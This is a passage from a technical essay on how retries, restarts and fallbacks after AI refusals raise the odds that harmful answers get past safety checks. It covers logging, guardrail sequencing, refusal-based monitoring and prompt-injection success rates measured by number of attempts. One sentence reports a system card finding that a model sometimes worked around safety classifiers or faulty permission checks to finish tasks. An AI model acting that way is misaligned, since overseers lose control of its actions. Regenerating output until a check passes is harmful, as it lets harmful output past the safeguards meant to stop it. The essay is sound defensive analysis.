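Another fix in August stopped the software from returning a cached refusal when the agent asked again. With caching on, a log from an earlier version might contain four refusals when the model had answered only once. At 95% confidence, four real refusals in a row would put an upper limit of 53% on p, while one refusal puts the limit at 95%. Anyone estimating p from older logs should check whether caching was on.

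Inspect also counts fallbacks for each test case and records which model handed over to which. Like Anthropic's own counts, Inspect's count includes later turns that went straight to the fallback model. UK AISI's sample script for finding fallbacks describes every one as a refused request, so it would mislabel these turns. An empty list of handovers identifies them.

### Does a fallback answer include the reason for the refusal?

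According to UK AISI's Inspect documentation, a response from a fallback model doesn't report the policy category of the refusal before it, such as cybersecurity or biology. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, the marker where one model takes over from another has a field for that category.

UK AISI's description matches an earlier version of the service. Anthropic listed only the two models' names in the marker in a mid-June 2026 version of the same page. A few days earlier, Willison (2026) had quoted an Anthropic announcement that reasons for refusals were "coming to server-side fallback in the next few days". Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) don't record when Anthropic added the field, but Anthropic runs the service and its current page includes the field, so Inspect's documentation is most likely out of date on this point.

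Because of this disagreement, Inspect's cost estimates come out too low after a fallback. Anthropic's charges for refusals before any output depend on the category, which Inspect's documentation treats as unavailable, so Inspect leaves these charges out. It isn't clear whether Inspect's logs preserve the category, but a tester can check the marker in one logged fallback.

Even in the current version, the refusal category can be empty, which Anthropic describes as normal when a refusal fits no named category. Turns that go straight to the fallback model have no marker.

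### The minimum record

To make retries visible, a harness needs to save one short row for each attempt. For the landlord's letter, the rows would be:

| Request | Attempt | Model | Outcome | Reason for trying again | Answer used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4817 | 1 | Model A | Written refusal | No subject line | No |
| 4817 | 2 | Model A | Written refusal | No subject line | No |
| 4817 | 3 | Model A | Complied | None | Yes |

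The request number is probably the hardest part to get right. The system has to assign it when the landlord's instruction arrives and keep the same number through every restart, subagent and model change. If a job scheduler restarts the agent five times and each run gets a new number, 18 attempts at one letter will look like six requests with three attempts each.

The outcome recorded for each attempt has to separate refusals from technical failures, which existing tools often don't do. For example, ngrok's gateway, which passes requests from programs to model providers, records each attempt, including which one supplied the answer and often why the gateway tried again. But the only outcomes it can record are succeeded, failed, timed out, stream failed and unknown, so a refusal that arrives as a successful response would presumably count as "succeeded".

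OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, includes a field for the reason a model stopped writing. That field can hold the marker for a classifier refusal, but the harness has to label written refusals itself. The harness should also save any category the provider gives. In a guide to fallback billing, Anthropic explains that some of the model's own refusals carry the same marker as classifier refusals, and that the category identifies which classifier blocked the request.

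Logging the reason for each retry helps engineers fix the problem. For example, an engineer who finds "No subject line" next to a written refusal knows which validator to change.

The rows don't have to include the text of the request or the answers, which matters for a hospital handling medical details. But labels can be wrong, so a team should keep the text of a small sample, where privacy rules allow, and have people check the labels against it.

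An operator can use these rows to calculate the refusal rate per attempt, the refusal rate per request and the share of completions that followed a refusal. In the example with 1,000 requests, these are 80%, 41% and 66%. The last measures the effect of retries most directly, because it is zero in a system that never retries a refused request or passes it to another model.

A company could keep all of this and still publish only the refusal rate that looks best. Kamimura (2026) proposed an internet standard for signed refusal records that outsiders could verify, in a draft that expired in August 2026. Kamimura was responding to an incident in which, by Kamimura's account, Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working. For a system that retries, the record would have to prove that a refusal took place and link it to any later attempt that complied.

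## Checking one attempt and checking the whole request

An operator can learn from a log that retries have led to harmful answers, but a safety check is meant to stop those answers before anyone receives them. Most such checks, including the classifiers that Anthropic and Microsoft run, evaluate one answer at a time. Such a check can do well in tests and still protect a system with retries rather poorly.

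Suppose the company behind the landlord's agent adds a check that catches 95% of forged court notices. Its miss rate, the share of harmful answers it lets through, is 5%. The harness treats a blocked notice like a refusal, so it discards the notice and sends the request again. Each new attempt may produce a forged notice that the check misses. The probability that a notice reaches the landlord therefore rises with the number of attempts, even though the check's accuracy stays the same.

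If p, the chance that the model complies on one attempt, is 0.1 and the miss rate m is 0.05, a single attempt gets a notice past the check with probability p × m, or 0.5%. Over k independent attempts, the chance that at least one notice gets through is

1 − (1 − p × m)^k

which is 2.0% for four attempts and 8.6% for 18. While the result is small, it is close to k × p × m. Halving the number of attempts therefore does about as much good as halving the miss rate, or as training that halves p, and it is usually much cheaper.

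### What the harness does after a block

The formula assumes the harness retries both when the model refuses and when the check blocks an answer. A harness may do only one of these, which changes the result substantially.

| What triggers another attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 18 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and blocks | 0.5% | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Refusals only | 0.5% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Blocks only | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

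If the harness stops retrying after a block, the check runs only on the first notice the model writes, so the risk can't exceed the check's 5% miss rate, however often the harness retries refusals. If the harness stops after a refusal, most series end after the first attempt, because this model refuses 90% of the time.

Retrying after blocks matters more when the model complies readily, for instance because a jailbreak has worked. If p is 0.9 and refusals are treated as final, the chance that a harmful answer gets through is 4.5% with one attempt, 14% with up to four and 29% with up to 18. Nearly all the protection then comes from the check, and each retry by the harness reduces that protection.

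Sometimes the model tries again without any retry code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of internally monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission-checking code to finish a user's task. A retry budget of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will stop when it is blocked.

### When a check misses the same things every time

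The formula also assumes that misses are independent. In practice a check probably has blind spots.

A check might never recognise 5% of harmful requests and always catch the rest. Its average miss rate would still be 5%, but the share of requests that get a harmful answer would be 1.7% within four attempts and 4.2% within 18. The 18-attempt figure is about half what the formula gives. The average doesn't show how high the risk is for the requests the check never recognises. Those requests are effectively unchecked, so a harmful answer gets through 34% of the time within four attempts and 85% within 18.

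A check can also have blind spots for certain styles of answer. Suppose 90% of the notices are blatant forgeries, which the check misses 1% of the time, and 10% look like samples from a training course, which it misses 41% of the time. The average miss rate is again 5%. If the style varies at random from one attempt to the next, the risk grows exactly as the formula predicts, so this kind of correlation gives no protection. But regenerating until the check approves favors the style it misses more often, so 82% of the notices that pass are disguised as samples, although only 10% of the notices the model writes are.

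Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a system that regenerates answers on purpose, to make them safer. One model proposes an answer, several copies of a model vote on it, and the first model tries again until enough of them approve. In one task, GPT-4o-mini had to stick to the right answer to a mathematics problem when a scripted user insisted on a wrong one. In the other, a customer service bot running GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret. With six checkers, wrong answers fell from 62% to 15.6% and leaks from 22% to 3.2%. (The 22% came from a calibration sample of 50. In the main run about 15% of the bot's answers leaked the password before checking, so the improvement was somewhat smaller than it looks.)

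Regeneration made both systems safer, which is consistent with the argument because both tasks have a safe answer that the checkers accept. The bot can decline to reveal the password, and its refusal wins the vote. The landlord's validator, by contrast, rejects every refusal, so if the model produces only refusals and forged notices, only forged notices get through. Giving the model a valid way to decline would make the landlord's harness much more like the password bot.

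The password results also show how correlated misses can be. Watts and Sokol's counts imply that the panel approved 32 of 168 leaks, or 19%. A single checker had approved 18% in calibration, so six checkers were no better at catching leaks than one. If their votes had been independent, the panel should have missed about 8%. (This figure assumes a threshold of three approvals out of six, which fits the paper's predictions, although the paper gives the threshold as four.) Apparently some leaks were easy for the model to overlook, so its six copies missed them together. The panel did reduce mistaken rejections, from about 5% for one checker to one of 969 safe answers.

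On the mathematics problem, however, a prediction based on independent votes was almost exactly right, at 15.5%. Whether misses cluster depends on the task, so an operator has to measure it.

With this kind of checking, each accepted answer to the mathematics problem cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one, and the same cost formula gives about 11 times for the password bot. Watts and Sokol estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would raise these multiples to 109 and 160. Their estimate assumes that the checkers prefer some safe answer to every unsafe one, and they concede that nobody can fully guarantee this. A sample of 50 or 100 answers can't rule out an unsafe one that the checkers favor.

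### Running the check again

Safety checks can also be retried. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* lets an operator arrange these checks, called guardrails, in a sequence and choose what happens when each one passes or fails. One documented pattern lists the same guardrail twice. If the first run fails, the guardrail runs again, and the request goes ahead if the second run passes.

LiteLLM suggests this for temporary problems such as timeouts and rate limits. But the documented settings offer only one action for a pass and one for a fail, so a genuine block would apparently be handled like a timeout. This is the same mistake as retrying a refusal because it looked like an error. The tool for testing a sequence does report errors separately from failures, but the documented settings don't include that distinction.

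If the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same text, a second run changes nothing. If its verdicts vary and the two runs are independent, the chance that at least one run misses rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The landlord's 18 attempts would then get a notice through 16% of the time instead of 8.6%.

LiteLLM's documentation also describes running a fast filter first and a stricter one only on requests the fast filter blocks. The stricter filter can allow harmless requests that were blocked by mistake, but it never checks requests the fast filter passed. The pair therefore misses at least as many harmful requests as the fast filter alone. If each filter independently missed 5%, the pair would miss 9.75%. The documentation's simpler policy runs all the guardrails and blocks a request if it fails any of them. That would cut the miss rate to 0.25% but block more harmless requests.

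### Using refusals as evidence

The best reply to the argument is that more attempts also give a monitor more evidence. A request-level check, which covers every attempt at a request, can use the refusals that a per-attempt check leaves out.

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the model refuses harmful requests on 90% of attempts and a certain kind of harmless request on 40%. Each refusal multiplies the odds that the request is harmful by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Four refusals in a row multiply them by about 26, which raises the probability from 1% to about 21%. If the model complies on the fifth attempt, its answer deserves more suspicion than the same answer on a first attempt.

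Extra attempts can make a system safer than a single attempt. The harness could draw four answers and release one only if at least three comply, instead of taking the first compliant answer. The table compares this rule with three others, for a harmful request with a p of 0.1 and a harmless one with a p of 0.98. The check misses 5% of harmful answers and, for simplicity, never blocks a harmless one.

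| Rule | Harmful request gets through | Harmless request gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.5% | 98% |
| Up to four attempts, take the first answer that passes | 2.0% | Over 99.9% |
| Four attempts, at least three must comply | 0.02% | 99.8% |
| One attempt, then after a refusal three more, which must all comply | 0.5% | 99.9% |

The third rule is about 27 times safer than a single attempt and makes fewer mistaken refusals, but it requires four calls for every request. The last rule requires extra calls only after a refusal, and its risk is almost the same as that of a single attempt.

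These rules work only if the model usually makes the right decision. A vote raises compliance with a harmful request from 90% to 95% when p is 0.9. It also doesn't help the nurse whose harmless question the model nearly always refuses. Even at a p of 0.6, the last rule would recover only 22% of wrongly refused requests, compared with 94% for three ordinary retries.

Counting refusals has the same weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals of test prompts implied an average p of only about 5%. If harmless requests that the model refuses have the same p as harmful ones, each further refusal doesn't help the monitor tell them apart. Counting refusals therefore works only if harmless requests have a clearly higher p, which is also the condition that justifies retrying refused requests.

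A request-level check can also raise more false alarms. If it stops a request whenever any answer triggers the classifier, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a harmless request that needs 18 attempts because of formatting errors has a 17% chance of being stopped by mistake. The threshold for the whole series must therefore be higher than the threshold for one answer. The check also needs the log to identify which attempts belong to the same request.

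### Remedies and their costs

The landlord's harness can make 18 attempts, three in each of six runs. With a p of 0.1 and a miss rate of 5%, stricter retry rules would reduce the risk as follows:

| Rule for refusals and blocks | Attempts | Notice gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 18 | 8.6% |
| No restart after a refusal or block | 3 | 1.5% |
| One retry in total, across all restarts | 2 | 1.0% |
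| The first refusal or block is final | 1 | 0.5% |

Treating a refusal as final means the operator loses the harmless requests that a retry would have recovered, but there were few of these among Haiku's refused test prompts.

The harness also has to recognise refusals, but it needn't do so perfectly. If it recognises a random 90% of them and retries only the rest, a request with a p of 0.1 gets a compliant answer within four attempts 11% of the time, compared with 10% for a single attempt and 34% if the harness retries every refusal. Overlooking one particular style of refusal, such as very short ones, is worse, because if the model always declines a request briefly, the harness would retry every refusal of that request.

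One compromise is to set a separate retry limit for refusals. The harness might allow five more tries for a missing subject line but only one after a refusal. Engineers keep the reliability they wanted from retries, and the first retry after a refusal recovers more harmless requests for each harmful one it lets through than later retries would. Someone must still decide which limit applies to an ambiguous answer, such as a letter that breaks off after an apology.

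Neither limit is of much use if a restart resets it. The harness therefore needs to store the verdict with the request, and every scheduler, subagent and fallback route needs to check it before trying again. This is mostly routine engineering, but it involves several teams, and the scheduler's owners may never have thought of their software as part of a safety system. Storing verdicts also makes mistakes last longer. If the model wrongly refuses the nurse's question about a sedative, the question could stay blocked all night, so a stored refusal needs an expiry time or a person who can overturn it. A stored refusal also covers only requests that the system recognises as the same, and the system may treat a reworded request as new.

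Escalation to a person works best where the stakes are high and refusals are few. If a product receives 10,000 requests a day and its model refuses 2% of them, reviewers get 200 cases a day, which is almost seven hours' work at two minutes each. Reviewers make mistakes too, so a rejected request shouldn't keep going to new reviewers until one approves it. Reviewers also need to read the earlier refusals, because an answer can look harmless on its own.

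For most everyday requests, the user is the easiest person to involve. Showing them the refusal stops the automatic retries and lets an honest user explain the request or ask for something else, though it doesn't settle whether the request was acceptable.

The landlord could then resend the request by hand. No limit inside the harness would prevent that, but a limit per account would, because it counts refusals over a day or a month across all of a user's requests, including reworded ones. But people with legitimate sensitive work also collect refusals. If a nurse asks 50 questions per shift and the model wrongly refuses 2% of them, the nurse gets about 20 refusals in a month of 20 shifts, and a hospital with hundreds of nurses on one account gets thousands. A limit on the share of requests refused would be fairer than a fixed number, although an attacker could get round it by adding harmless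 requests. An attacker can also open more accounts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, one attempt from each of 100 accounts gives a 39% chance of at least one success. Like charges for refusals, account limits are useful against casual persistence but weak against organised attackers.

### Reporting safety at the number of attempts the system allows

A company might require that no more than 1% of requests like the landlord's get through. If 0.5% get through in a test of single attempts, the system passes. But if the deployed harness makes up to four attempts per request, 2.0% get through and the system should have failed. With 18 attempts, the per-attempt rate would have to be about 0.056% or lower to meet the requirement. A safety result is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts it covers, and the number the deployed system allows is the one that matters to users.

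Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list mixing single-attempt and many-attempt results among the common flaws in safety research. They also list testing models only when they always pick the most likely token at each step, which hides the variation that retries exploit.

The number of attempts can change which of two attacks looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack that rewrites a request and another that wraps it in fiction, using the open model Vicuna. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points under the original settings, which allowed it up to 25 answers and the fictional attack only one. When both attacks could draw at most five answers, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack ran, so the number of answers may not explain the whole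 reversal.

Tests of agent hijacking already report results by number of attempts. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent will follow them instead of the user's. In January 2025, NIST's US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five malicious tasks. The tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25.

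Newer figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for late 2025. VentureBeat covers the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, including its results for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. The last column below shows the result expected if each attempt independently had the same chance of success as the first.

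| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts | Expected if attempts were alike and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% within 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

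The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. In every row, the success rate grows more slowly than the simple formula predicts, presumably because attacks differ in p just as requests do. The evaluator therefore has to measure the success rate for 15 attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

Progress has been rapid. On the test used for Opus 5, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the average success rate is 2.3%.

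The Opus 4.6 figures are also relevant to per-attempt checks. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

Hijacking, however, differs from a refused request because the user's own request is legitimate and the attacker's instructions come from elsewhere. An agent that resists may ignore those instructions and finish the job, which leaves the harness no refusal to retry. Resistance to hijacking also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse malicious requests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported hijacking test. But as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. The hijacking figures are a good example of how to report results,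 but they don't measure how often an agent will comply with a harmful request after several refusals.

Choosing the number of attempts is easier for retries than for attacks, because a harness's retry limit is a setting that its operator can look up, though the count must also include restarts. Nobody knows in advance how persistent an attacker will be. A later hijacking competition, which NIST helped to analyse, drew more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 19,000 per model.

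The test should also use the same standing instructions as the deployed system. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on claude.ai than through the API without standing instructions, but an operator who writes different instructions can't assume the same benefit. To find out what the harness itself adds, an operator can compare its results with those from sending the unchanged request the same number of times, as Nguyen and colleagues advise for testing attacks. If the harness gets more compliance in four attempts than four plain repetitions do, something other than the number of attempts is responsible, perhaps the harness's correction messages.

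A model developer can't know every customer's retry settings, but it could publish refusal results for several numbers of attempts, such as one, four, 18 and 100. An operator whose harness resends requests unchanged could then use the figure that matches its settings, while an operator whose harness alters the conversation would need to run its own test. In both cases, raising the retry limit from three to ten changes the system's safety, so the operator should repeat the safety test before release, as it would for a new model.
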